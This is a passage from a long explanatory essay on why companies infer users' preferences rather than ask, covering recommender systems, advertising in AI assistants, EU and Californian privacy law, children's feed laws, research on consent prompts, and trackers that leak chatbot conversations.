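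These are a model's predictions and were not measured by giving members worse recommendations. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how often different kinds of title appeared, and its predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually watched. The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to members.

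### If asking were free

Even if asking cost nothing, a company could still prefer behaviour to answers, because behaviour may predict people's choices better. Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries found that behaviour had a small advantage, but the advantage depends on which behaviour the company observes. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers while software recorded what they looked at, in what order and for how long. The annotators later watched replays and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers then gave language models a few examples of each person's judgments and had the models predict other judgments by the same person.

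Adding the spoken reasons improved predictions most. The best setup was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. The interface recordings were cheaper to collect but often made predictions worse. Chang and colleagues got useful information from mouse movements, but they trained software to interpret them, whereas He and colleagues put the logs straight into a prompt. A company that wants better predictions therefore has reason to record choices, but it may learn more by asking people to explain them than by recording every mouse movement.

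Companies may also distrust what people say. Netflix's members gave documentaries five stars and then watched silly films. Companies have more reason to distrust an answer that could be used against the person giving it. A woman going to New York can safely tell a friend that she would pay $250 for a hotel. If she knows that the hotel will see her answer before it sets the price, she has a reason to say $180. A company can usually take users' answers at face value if it uses them only to serve those users, but also using them to set prices gives users a reason to mislead it.

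Behaviour can also be misleading, for example about privacy. People often say they value their privacy and then give up their data for very little, which some economists take as evidence that they don't care much about privacy. In the two-sister example, the company ends up with 63% of the information about the woman, and she accepts $22.20. An observer might conclude that her price for all of it would be about $35. She would actually want $100, but she accepts so little because the company would have learned most of that 63% even if she had refused to sell.

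Advertising gives companies another use for what they learn about users. Bergemann and colleagues describe targeted advertising as the main source of revenue for digital platforms, and companies have begun to use AI assistants for it too. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* reported that Microsoft planned to choose advertisements in its Copilot chatbot based on the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. OpenAI said at the time that it had no current interest in putting advertisements in ChatGPT, but it began doing so in 2026. Meta now uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target advertising.

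A user who asks an assistant for a quiet hotel is stating a preference, but the company makes a passive inference if it later uses that request to pick an advertisement for earplugs. Advertising revenue can also encourage a company to ask questions. If a question costs the company 2 cents in lost business and the answer raises its expected advertising revenue by 5 cents, the company will ask, even if the answer doesn't improve the hotel recommendation. Advertising therefore better explains why a company wants to know more about people than why it would avoid asking them.

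Retention is a more specific reason to prefer inference. *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, by Tolety, Mika and colleagues, describes personalisation as a "moat" that makes users less likely to leave for a competitor. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. How well personalisation retains users probably depends on how the company learns their preferences. If it uses a ten-question form, a rival can offer the same form, and the user can switch in a few minutes. A profile built from two years of conversations is much harder to reproduce. If questions were free to ask, the form would be even easier to copy, so a company that wanted to keep its users would have more reason to rely on the profile.

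### The subscription argument

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender system replied to worries of this kind in an online forum. The engineer argued that Netflix has a financial incentive to maximise subscriptions, not viewing, so if people pay for what they want, the company should want to give it to them. On this argument, the company's incentive would conflict with people's wants only if their spending didn't match those wants. The engineer also asked whether, if recommendations based on stated preferences made more people cancel, this would show that their true preference was not to have Netflix.

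A subscription service risks losing customers who regret using it every evening, while a free service can go on earning money from their attention. But a monthly payment is very weak evidence of what someone wants. It shows only that the whole service seems worth the price to them, or that they haven't got round to cancelling.

Suppose a service costs $15 a month and has 100 subscribers. Under one recommender, 90 of them value it at $25 and the other ten value it at $14, so those ten leave. Under another, all 100 value it at $16 and stay. The company earns $1,350 a month with the first recommender and $1,500 with the second, but the value subscribers get beyond what they pay falls from $900 to $100. The company therefore has an incentive to please people who are close to leaving, even if everyone else gets a worse service. The second recommender is a risk, though, because a $2 price rise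 or a slightly better rival could drive away every subscriber.

Cancellations are also too slow and too rare to be useful for training a recommender every day. Zielnicki and colleagues use engagement and the variety of what people watch as proxies, citing earlier research that links both to satisfaction and retention. So a company that wants subscriptions still spends much of its effort predicting and increasing viewing. Netflix has also sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since 2022, where viewing earns money directly.

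Some people might cancel Netflix because the recommendations they asked for were dull. Others might watch the documentaries they had meant to see and decide that they no longer needed the service. Netflix loses the same revenue in both cases, and it would have to ask people why they left to know which had happened.

Netflix relies mainly on subscriptions and YouTube mainly on advertising, but both moved from using ratings towards using behavioural data. YouTube then put more effort into surveys than Netflix did. A company's main source of revenue therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will ask its users what they want.

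## What privacy law requires companies to ask

Privacy law can require a company to ask its users a question even when watching them would be cheaper. But the question is usually whether the company may use their data, so the company doesn't learn what they want from the answer. If its customers consent, a hotel site can infer their tastes from their bookings for years without asking what they like.

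The hotel example can show how much difference this makes. A company that loses 0.2 by asking a question and 0.4 by guessing wrong will guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. Suppose the law adds a cost $c$ to every guess, made up of expected fines and the work of documenting the inference. With $k$ as the cost of asking and $sL$ as the company's loss from a mistake, its threshold becomes

$$p_{\text{company}} = 1 - \frac{k - c}{sL}$$

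If $c$ is 0.15, the threshold rises to 87.5%, the same as the traveller's own. A consent rule raises it much less. If one consent prompt costs the company 0.2 but covers the next ten bookings, it adds 0.02 per booking, and the threshold rises only to 55%. The rule matters more for users who refuse, because the company must ask them what they want or show them the same hotels as everyone else. If the law makes stored answers cost as much as stored guesses, the threshold doesn't change.

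### The steps in European law

Under the GDPR, personal data include other people's conclusions about someone. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A hotel site's note that a customer likes the city centre is personal data too, whether she said so or the site worked it out.

The GDPR lists six legal bases for making and using the note, and the site needs one of them. Three matter most here. Consent requires the user to agree first, and she can withdraw it later. Contract covers whatever the site must do to deliver what she signed up for, such as giving her name to the hotel. Legitimate interest lets the site go ahead without permission if it has a lawful aim, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and the user's interests don't outweigh its own.

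The company also has to state its purpose when it collects the data. It can reuse the data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what the person would expect and how sensitive the data are. Recommending hotels to someone who has booked hotels is probably compatible, but telling an insurer how often she stays near nightclubs probably isn't. This rule limits how much a company can profit from new uses of behavioural data.

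Users have a right to object to data processing based on legitimate interest, so it works as an opt-out. A user can object for reasons related to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the company is profiling her for direct marketing, it must stop regardless of her reasons.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or certain other sensitive facts. Companies cannot process these data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but legitimate interest and contract are not.

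A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless the service the user asked for strictly needs it. This is the main reason European websites have cookie banners.

Asking for a preference makes some of these steps easier. A customer who answers a question about quiet hotels can see why the site wants to know, so the site can more easily argue that she expects it to use her answer. The site still needs a legal basis to keep the answer.

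### Meta's search for a legal basis

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook, now Meta, from combining people's Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites without their consent. Meta challenged the decision, and a German court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* examined the possible legal bases in turn.

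Meta argued that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. The court held that processing must be "objectively indispensable" to a main purpose of the contract. It accepted that users may find personalised content useful but doubted that a social network needed it, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. The same reasoning could apply to a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, even if the feed carries no advertisements.

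On legitimate interest, the court said that users of a free social network wouldn't reasonably expect it to use their data to personalise advertising without their consent. It also doubted that improving the product could justify processing on Meta's scale, but left that question to the German court.

A dominant company can still obtain valid consent. But users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service, and the company must offer them an equivalent version, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

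Lawyers disagreed about how far the judgment went. Computer Weekly reported the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's view that nobody in the EU could now run targeted advertising without freely given consent. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) argued that the judgment left room for legitimate interest. This narrower reading is easier to defend for a small shop that recommends products from its own sales records than for Meta, which was combining data from much of the internet. The dispute soon mattered less for Meta. According to the law firm William Fry's *AdTech update*, the company had changed its legal basis from contract to legitimate interest in April 2023, and it moved to consent after the judgment.

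### Consent under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, requires consent for some uses of data. Under Article 5(2), companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" need a user's consent to combine personal data from a main platform with data from their other services, and can't rely on contract or legitimate interest instead. If the user refuses, the company has to wait a year before asking again for the same purpose.

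Booking is one of the gatekeepers. Article 5(2) doesn't stop Booking.com from inferring a customer's taste in hotels from her reservations on the site, but the company would need her consent to combine those reservations with her searches on Kayak, which the same group owns.

In November 2023, Meta responded to the law by offering Europeans a choice between paying for a subscription and agreeing to personalised advertising. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million because users who refused personalised advertising had no free version that used less of their data. The fine covered the period from March 2024 until Meta introduced a version with less personalised advertisements that November. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose between full and more limited personalisation from January 2026.

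The fine equaled about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue, so the money alone gave Meta little reason to change. The law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and daily penalties if a company keeps breaking the rules.

### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

A Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the state published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes how one person failed to file a declaration and challenged the penalty. A Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice whether publishing a partner's name counted as publishing sensitive data.

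In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice held that data that can indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the GDPR's stricter protection. For example, a name is ordinary data, but a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from the name of their partner. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that a company using such data needs both an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

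The deduction doesn't have to be certain. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy (C-21/23), the Court of Justice held that orders for non-prescription medicines were health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else. The court had already said in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* warns that, by this logic, almost any information could reveal something sensitive. A hotel booking near a cancer clinic might reveal an illness, and a request for a halal breakfast might reveal a religion. If the rule covers all such bookings, a hotel site needs explicit consent just to keep its records. A narrower rule could cover only those who actually draw the conclusion, but it would not have covered the Lithuanian authorities, who published a name without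 drawing any conclusion from it.

### Training AI without asking

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest for AI training if they pass the usual three-part test.

First, the developer's aim must be lawful, clearly defined and real. The board's example is building a conversational assistant. The developer must then show that it couldn't achieve this aim with less personal data or none. Finally, it must weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean that people could reasonably expect it.

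A developer can tip the balance in its favor with safeguards: replacing names with codes, waiting between collecting the data and training on them, and letting people opt out beforehand without giving a reason. If a developer trains a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the data or even the model.

In May 2025 Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts and their conversations with its assistant. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and offered a form for objections. A consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused. Meta therefore did not have to ask for permission, and people who didn't want to take part had to find and submit the form.

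The board's opinion doesn't analyse Article 9, the rule on sensitive data. This is a large gap for chatbots because people often tell them about their health. A developer can pass the three-part test and still have no Article 9 exception that allows it to process this data.

### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would narrow the definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI under legitimate interest, and let people answer the tracking question once in their browser instead of on every website. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the promised saving as €5 billion by 2029.

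On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The member states rejected the new definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but agreed to clarify the legal ground for AI training and to allow some use of sensitive data in it, with safeguards. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), developers could train on personal data under legitimate interest, and people would keep their right to object.

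The member states also rejected the browser setting. Instead, they would exempt more purposes from consent, such as measuring a site's audience. Where a site still had to ask, it couldn't ask again for four months. People would see fewer banners under this plan, partly because companies could track them for more purposes without asking.

None of this is law yet. Parliament needs its own position before the three institutions can negotiate a final text, and in October Rudl expected one in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, by the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament had paused its talks by early December because of a split in its largest group, the European People's Party.

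### California's treatment of inferences

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, doesn't require companies to have a legal basis for using personal information. A company covered by the law can generally collect and use this information if it tells people what it is doing, and they can then object to certain uses. But the law covers inferences more explicitly than the GDPR does. Its definition of personal information includes inferences drawn from other data to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes.

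In 2022 California's attorney general concluded in a formal opinion, No. 20-303, that people generally have a right to see the inferences a company has made about them, even if the company made those inferences itself or drew them from public records. A company can protect its algorithm as a trade secret, but that doesn't automatically let it withhold the inferences the algorithm produced about a customer.

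The right to delete is weaker, because it covers only information that the company collected from the person. A customer can have her booking history and any preferences she stated deleted, but the company may be able to keep its inference that she likes city centres.

Californians can also tell companies to stop selling their data or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across websites. Companies must honour a browser signal that makes this request automatically, and a 2025 state law requires browsers to offer one from January 2027. This is similar to the browser setting that the EU's member states rejected, though California's is an opt-out.

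### A pregnancy inferred from shopping questions

Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant for unscented body lotion, folic acid tablets and trousers with a soft waistband. She doesn't mention a baby. The assistant saves the note "probably pregnant" and suggests prams the following week.

If a woman in France asks a shopping assistant for maternity trousers, the company can usually rely on its contract with her to process the data needed to find them. It can't easily use the contract to justify saving a note that she is pregnant, because the assistant can find the trousers without it. Legitimate interest might cover a note that she prefers unscented products, but pregnancy is health data, so the company also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The note is sensitive even though the assistant only guessed that she was pregnant, and it would still be sensitive if she was shopping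 for her sister.

The company therefore needs her explicit consent before it saves the note. But by the time it asks "May we remember that you're pregnant?", it has already made the inference, and someone else may see the question on her screen. It could instead ask all users at the start whether the assistant may remember health details, or train the assistant not to infer them. Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant remembers health details only on request, so it waits for her to say "I'm pregnant, remember that", which is explicit elicitation.

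Her original questions are a harder case because asking about both folic acid and soft waistbands suggests a pregnancy, even if the assistant never records that inference. Under the broad reading of the Lithuanian case, the company may need her explicit consent to keep the conversation.

If she lives in California, the company can generally save the note without asking. The note is sensitive personal information because it concerns her health. She can ask to see it, and can tell the company to use it only for what an average customer would expect from the service. But to do either, she has to suspect that the note exists, and the pram suggestions may be her only clue.

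| What the company does | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the trousers | Contract is usually enough | Notice is enough |
| Saves "prefers unscented products" | Legitimate interest may be enough, and she can object | Notice is enough, and she can ask to see it |
| Saves "probably pregnant" | Explicit consent | Notice is usually enough, and she can limit its use |
| Sells that note to a pram shop | Explicit consent for that purpose | Usually allowed until she opts out |

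For the last two rows, California's regulations also require a company to get consent before using data in a way the person would not reasonably expect. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, sending advertisers the titles of articles people had read, some of which suggested a diagnosis. A shop that sold its guesses about which customers were pregnant could face a similar case.

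Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from non-health data. The company must get consent to collect this information unless it needs it for something the person requested. A woman in Seattle would therefore have protection closer to the French customer's than to the Californian's.

### Feeds for children

New York and California have passed laws that limit how social media platforms rank posts for children. These laws come closer than general privacy law to favouring users' explicit requests over their observed behaviour.

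New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires platforms to get a parent's verified consent before giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed". Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* describes this as a feed of user-generated media that a platform selects or ranks using the user's earlier interactions or information persistently associated with the user or device. The rules apply to platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20% of their time there on such feeds. They don't restrict search results, or recommendations that respond to an "express and unambiguous" request for certain media.

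For example, a 15-year-old who follows a football club can see its posts without a parent's consent, but the platform needs that consent to use her likes to choose more football videos for her. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that New York's restrictions cover feeds based on likes.

The rules favour only some kinds of asking. If a girl ticks "football" in a list of interests, she has told the platform what she wants, but the platform stores her answer as information about her. It is unclear whether a general interest counts as a request for specific media. To be safe, a platform could show her the newest posts from accounts she follows without asking about her interests.

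California's version, SB 976 (2024), also requires a parent's consent for feeds that use personal information to rank posts, with similar exceptions for express requests. The law initially applies only when a platform knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 platforms must take steps to establish users' ages.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has challenged both laws under the First Amendment, arguing that platforms express themselves through how they arrange posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that choosing posts according to a platform's own standards is expressive, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

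If a platform says that its feed simply gives users what their clicks reveal they want, it weakens its claim that the feed is the platform's own speech. Emphasising its own choices, such as X's decision to favour replies over likes, strengthens that claim but makes it harder to present the ranking as the user's preference.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left most of California's law in place. It said that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't challenge the feed rules on behalf of all its members. However, the court blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from children by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges that November.

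The New York case is at an earlier stage. NetChoice sued on 23 November 2026, arguing that the rules also burden adults, who must prove their age to keep a personalised feed (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026). The rules take effect on 25 January 2027 unless the court blocks them. Common Sense Media (2026) and other child-safety groups support the rules, while NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* argues that the state shouldn't replace parents.

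### Protection, large firms and extra prompts

Supporters of these laws can point out that users can't bargain over inferences they don't know about. A woman who buys folic acid tablets and asks an assistant about trousers doesn't know that it has inferred she is pregnant. If that inference reaches her employer or an abusive partner, the company bears little of the harm. A rule that makes the company ask first or pay a fine shifts some of that burden to it.

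But individual consent doesn't protect people well when their data reveals information about each other. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, two sisters sell their data too cheaply because each has already lost much of her privacy through the other's data. A consent prompt wouldn't change this, since both sisters agree to the sale. Limits on what a company may do with the data would protect them better, because those limits apply whatever either sister chooses.

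Critics say that privacy rules favour large firms, which can spread the cost of legal work over more users. A large platform can also ask once for permission to use data from many activities, while small companies each have to ask separately.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effects faded by the end of the year but persisted among advertising suppliers. The researchers didn't attribute the increase in concentration to consent requests, so it is better evidence about the cost of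 legal risk than about the cost of asking users.

Loosening the rules could also help large firms. The privacy group noyb argues in *Ranking* that the Digital Omnibus mainly benefits big technology and AI companies, which have the most data to train on. Robin Berjon argues in Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) that unpredictable rules favour established companies because they can withstand the uncertainty. The Digital Markets Act avoids part of the problem by applying its consent rule only to gatekeepers.

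European law also leaves large firms an advantage when users switch services. Under the GDPR's right to data portability, people can transfer the data they gave one company to another. In 2017 guidance, European regulators interpreted this to include people's activity history but not what the company inferred from it. A traveller can take her stated preferences and past bookings to a rival site, but the rival has to work out her tastes again.

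The complaint that consent prompts are useless is strongest when refusing is difficult or people click without reading. In those cases, the prompt takes up the user's time, and the company gets permission without learning anything about what she wants. For example, a hotel site doesn't learn from a traveller's click on "accept" that she wants to stay near her sister in Queens.

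## What research shows about consent prompts

Privacy law has made companies ask for permission billions of times, so researchers know far more about consent prompts than about AI assistants' clarifying questions. But consent prompts are unusual questions, because the company that writes them usually profits from one of the answers.

### The time it would take to read

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. A typical policy on 75 popular sites had about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read. At 1,462 sites a year, that came to 244 hours per person, or 40 minutes a day. Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online at the time.

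Looking for particular facts was no quicker. In an online study, people typically took 18 to 26 minutes to answer five questions about one policy.

McDonald and Cranor valued the time Americans would need to read website privacy policies at $781 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion for all American online advertising in 2007. Wages, policies and browsing habits have changed since then, and the researchers had to extrapolate the number of sites people visited from monthly counts, but better data would hardly have closed such a wide gap. Informed consent would have taken up time worth far more than the advertising earned, and websites could carry on only because almost nobody read the policies.

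### Buttons, boxes and extra clicks

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) showed different cookie banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Some banners listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box to tick for each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started out empty, compared with 84% when they started out ticked.

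These percentages leave out the many visitors who ignored the banner. Among all visitors, pre-ticked boxes led about 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users to accept everything. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, found similar results among 3 million users of 2,000 websites, with acceptance rates of 6% with empty boxes and 99% with pre-ticked ones.

In a sample of 1,000 European consent banners from August 2018, Utz and colleagues found that only 3% showed one button to accept and another to decline. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found pre-ticked boxes, which the GDPR rules out, on 56% of the 680 British websites they examined. Only 12% of the sites met three basic requirements: no pre-ticked boxes, an explicit act of consent, and a way to refuse that was as easy as accepting.

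Nouwens and colleagues tested eight consent prompt designs on 40 people in the United States, using a browser extension that added the prompts to websites the participants normally visited. When the researchers moved the "reject all" button off the first page, acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. When they listed the purposes or the companies involved on the first page, acceptance fell by 8 to 20 points.

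A sample of forty people, most of them students, is small. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a similar test with 563 Americans and found a smaller effect on acceptance. When their banner showed buttons for accepting, rejecting and changing settings, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time during ordinary browsing, rejected them 14% of the time, and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time. Hiding the reject button behind an extra click cut rejections by 9 percentage points, about two thirds, but raised acceptance by only 5 points.

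Hiding the accept button lowered acceptance by 43 points, while changes to colour and order moved it by less than 4. Most of the people who would have accepted closed the banner instead of looking for the button. If one extra click can change so many answers, most people probably don't care much about the cookies on any one site.

The 61% is probably too high for Americans in general, because everyone in the study had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing. People who dislike tracking would be more likely to refuse.

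Farronato and colleagues also found that about 52% of participants believed closing a banner rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. A company that infers consent from a closed banner will therefore often do so for people who meant to refuse.

### Why the same people seem to want different things

iPhone users appear to be more protective of their privacy than people browsing the web. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask before they track users across other companies' apps and websites. Adjust, which measures advertising for app makers, reports that 35% of users who saw this prompt in the second quarter of 2025 agreed. Its figure had been 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. A similar firm, AppsFlyer, put consent at 50% in April 2025, as Advanced Television's *Data* (2025) reports.

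The two firms presumably measure different apps. Adjust's percentage also leaves out some of the people who most dislike tracking. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that users can stop apps from asking at all. Those who do so refuse tracking without ever seeing the prompt.

Apple's wording lowers consent too. Apple uses one prompt for personalised advertisements in its own apps and requires other companies to use a different one. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults one of the two at random, and the prompt for other companies reduced agreement by 12.4 points. Because the assignment was random, different attitudes to privacy can't explain the gap.

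People are much more likely to consent to tracking when refusing costs money. Some European news sites make visitors choose between paying for a subscription and accepting tracking, as Meta did in 2023. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against these offers, has quoted an industry executive's claim that 99.9% of visitors accept tracking when the alternative costs €1.99.

| Prompt | Share who consented | Who is counted |
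|---|---|---|
| German shop's banner, boxes empty | 0.16% | Visitors who accepted or declined everything |
| German shop's banner, boxes ticked | 84% | Visitors who accepted or declined everything |
| American test banner, all options visible | 61% | All choices in ordinary browsing, including closing the banner |
| Apple's tracking prompt | 35% or 50% | App users, as measured by two firms |
| Pay €1.99 or accept tracking | 99.9% | Website visitors, according to an industry executive |

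The woman going to New York could appear in every row of this table. She leaves the German shop's boxes unchanged, accepts cookies on a site she knows, refuses when a game asks to track her, and accepts tracking on a news site because she doesn't want to get out her bank card for €1.99. Even her refusal to pay is weak evidence of how much she values privacy because, as with the two sisters who sold their data too cheaply, she may think other companies already know most of what the news site would learn.

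In experimental work by Farronato and colleagues, 31% of participants made different choices on different websites when the consent prompt's design stayed the same, and 69% did when the design varied too. Some of the variation reflects real preferences, since people were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government websites and more willing on sites they visited regularly.

Nouwens and colleagues also showed participants a chart of their choices and asked how well it matched their ideal. Five people, who had always accepted or always refused, were satisfied. Of the 25 others whose replies the paper breaks down, 11 somewhat agreed with their choices, 3 were neutral and 11 disagreed. The most common explanation for a mismatch was the design of the pop-ups.

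### Approving prompts unread

People who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt can learn to dismiss it without reading it, which researchers call habituation. Many responses to cookie banners look like this. Visitors to the German shop typically answered a simple banner in four or five seconds, and one that listed categories or companies in seven or eight. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, people stayed on the first page of the pop-up 93% of the time, and they chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. Those who accepted every time said they "just did it to make the window go away".

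People who answer a consent banner quickly may be doing so out of habit, or they may have already decided to refuse all tracking and have no need to read it. Farronato and colleagues tested for fatigue directly by showing some participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and others at most once an hour. The two groups made similar choices, although people became more likely to close banners as the study went on. A week of extra banners may not add much to a habit built up over years.

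Ignoring the details can also be sensible. At the $36 an hour that Farronato and colleagues use for the value of people's time, reading a policy for ten minutes costs $6. That isn't worthwhile if a fully informed answer would leave the reader only 10 cents better off. The next website has a different policy, which would cost another $6 to read. People who skip every policy may therefore still care about privacy.

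### Phones that predict the answer

Asking about every use of data would be impossible on a smartphone. In a 2015 study, Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how often apps on 36 people's Android phones used protected resources such as location and contacts. The apps made more than 100,000 requests per person per day. When the researchers later asked about a sample of these, participants said they would have liked to block more than a third.

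Phones usually show a prompt the first time an app requests access to something, then save the user's answer for later requests. But someone who lets an app use her location while she is looking at a map may not want it to check where she is when the phone is in her bag.

In 2017, the same group trained a model to predict people's permission decisions. The training data covered decisions from 131 people, the circumstances of each request and each person's phone habits. The model predicted decisions correctly 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as the method of asking once. The researchers proposed that a phone allow or deny requests by itself when the model was confident and ask the user when it wasn't. Horvitz's email assistant used a similar rule to decide when to open a calendar.

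Because asking is burdensome, these researchers inferred consent itself. Their approach could make the remaining prompts more useful, since people who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully. Nouwens and colleagues also mention "consent predictors" as one way to spare people detailed choices.

However, the 96.8% measures how well the model predicted people's answers, which may not be the answers they would endorse. If people tap "allow" out of habit, a model can predict every tap and still give away data they would rather keep. A prediction also wouldn't count as consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act by the person. The risk also depends on who controls the model. A phone maker may lose little when a user refuses an app's request, but an app developer that relies on advertising would have a reason to make the model predict "allow" in uncertain cases.

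### Training on chats by default

AI companies generally decide for users whether to train on their conversations, and let them object afterwards. In a 2025 review, King and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often left out important details, so the review is better evidence of what the companies say they may do than of what they actually do.

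*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of several assistants can turn off the training setting, and can typically keep a single conversation out of training by opening a temporary chat.

Anthropic previously didn't train on most consumer chats. In August 2025 it started asking users whether it could, using a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on. Users who left the switch on also allowed the company to keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The German experiment suggests that many people will leave such a switch on even though they would never have turned it on themselves.

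The companies want data, and these defaults get them more of it by counting inaction as agreement. The expense and effort of asking can't explain the defaults, because a switch that starts off costs no more to build than one that starts on and takes users no longer to read. The companies generally don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, probably because a business that dislikes the terms can take its contract elsewhere.

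### Trackers inside chatbots

Opting out of training doesn't necessarily stop information about a conversation from reaching other companies. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded what their websites sent elsewhere. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's web address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media services.

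Three of the chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. All three privacy policies named some companies that receive data but left out Clarity.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including some that specialise in health, law or education. Of these, 21 sent conversation titles to tracking companies and nine sent users' exact words. One health chatbot passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

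Much of this happens because chatbots use tracking software designed for ordinary websites. The software reports the title of each page someone opens. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot gives each conversation its own page and uses a summary of the user's question as the title. In 15 of the 21 cases, a single company received both the conversation's title or text and the user's email address. A tracking company could therefore infer that a particular person might be pregnant, even if the chatbot's developer had never inferred it.

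Bekos and colleagues accepted every consent prompt, so their results don't show whether refusing would have helped. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues compared consent choices on nine AI services and found that some trackers started only after users accepted optional cookies. But refusing didn't always prevent data sharing in the same research group's earlier tests of four chatbots, described in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026). On Claude, refusing kept Meta's tracker from starting, but a customer-support tool still received the address of each conversation. Grok sent conversation titles to Google Analytics whatever the user chose.

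Bekos and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok had since removed the trackers that collected information about conversations, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

Private chat modes protected users from trackers better than refusing cookies did. Jazlan and colleagues tested the seven chatbots that offered a private mode and found that no outside company received the conversation or the user's identity in those modes. The notices introducing these modes mainly cover storage, training and personalisation, so a user worried about trackers might not realise that a private chat would help.

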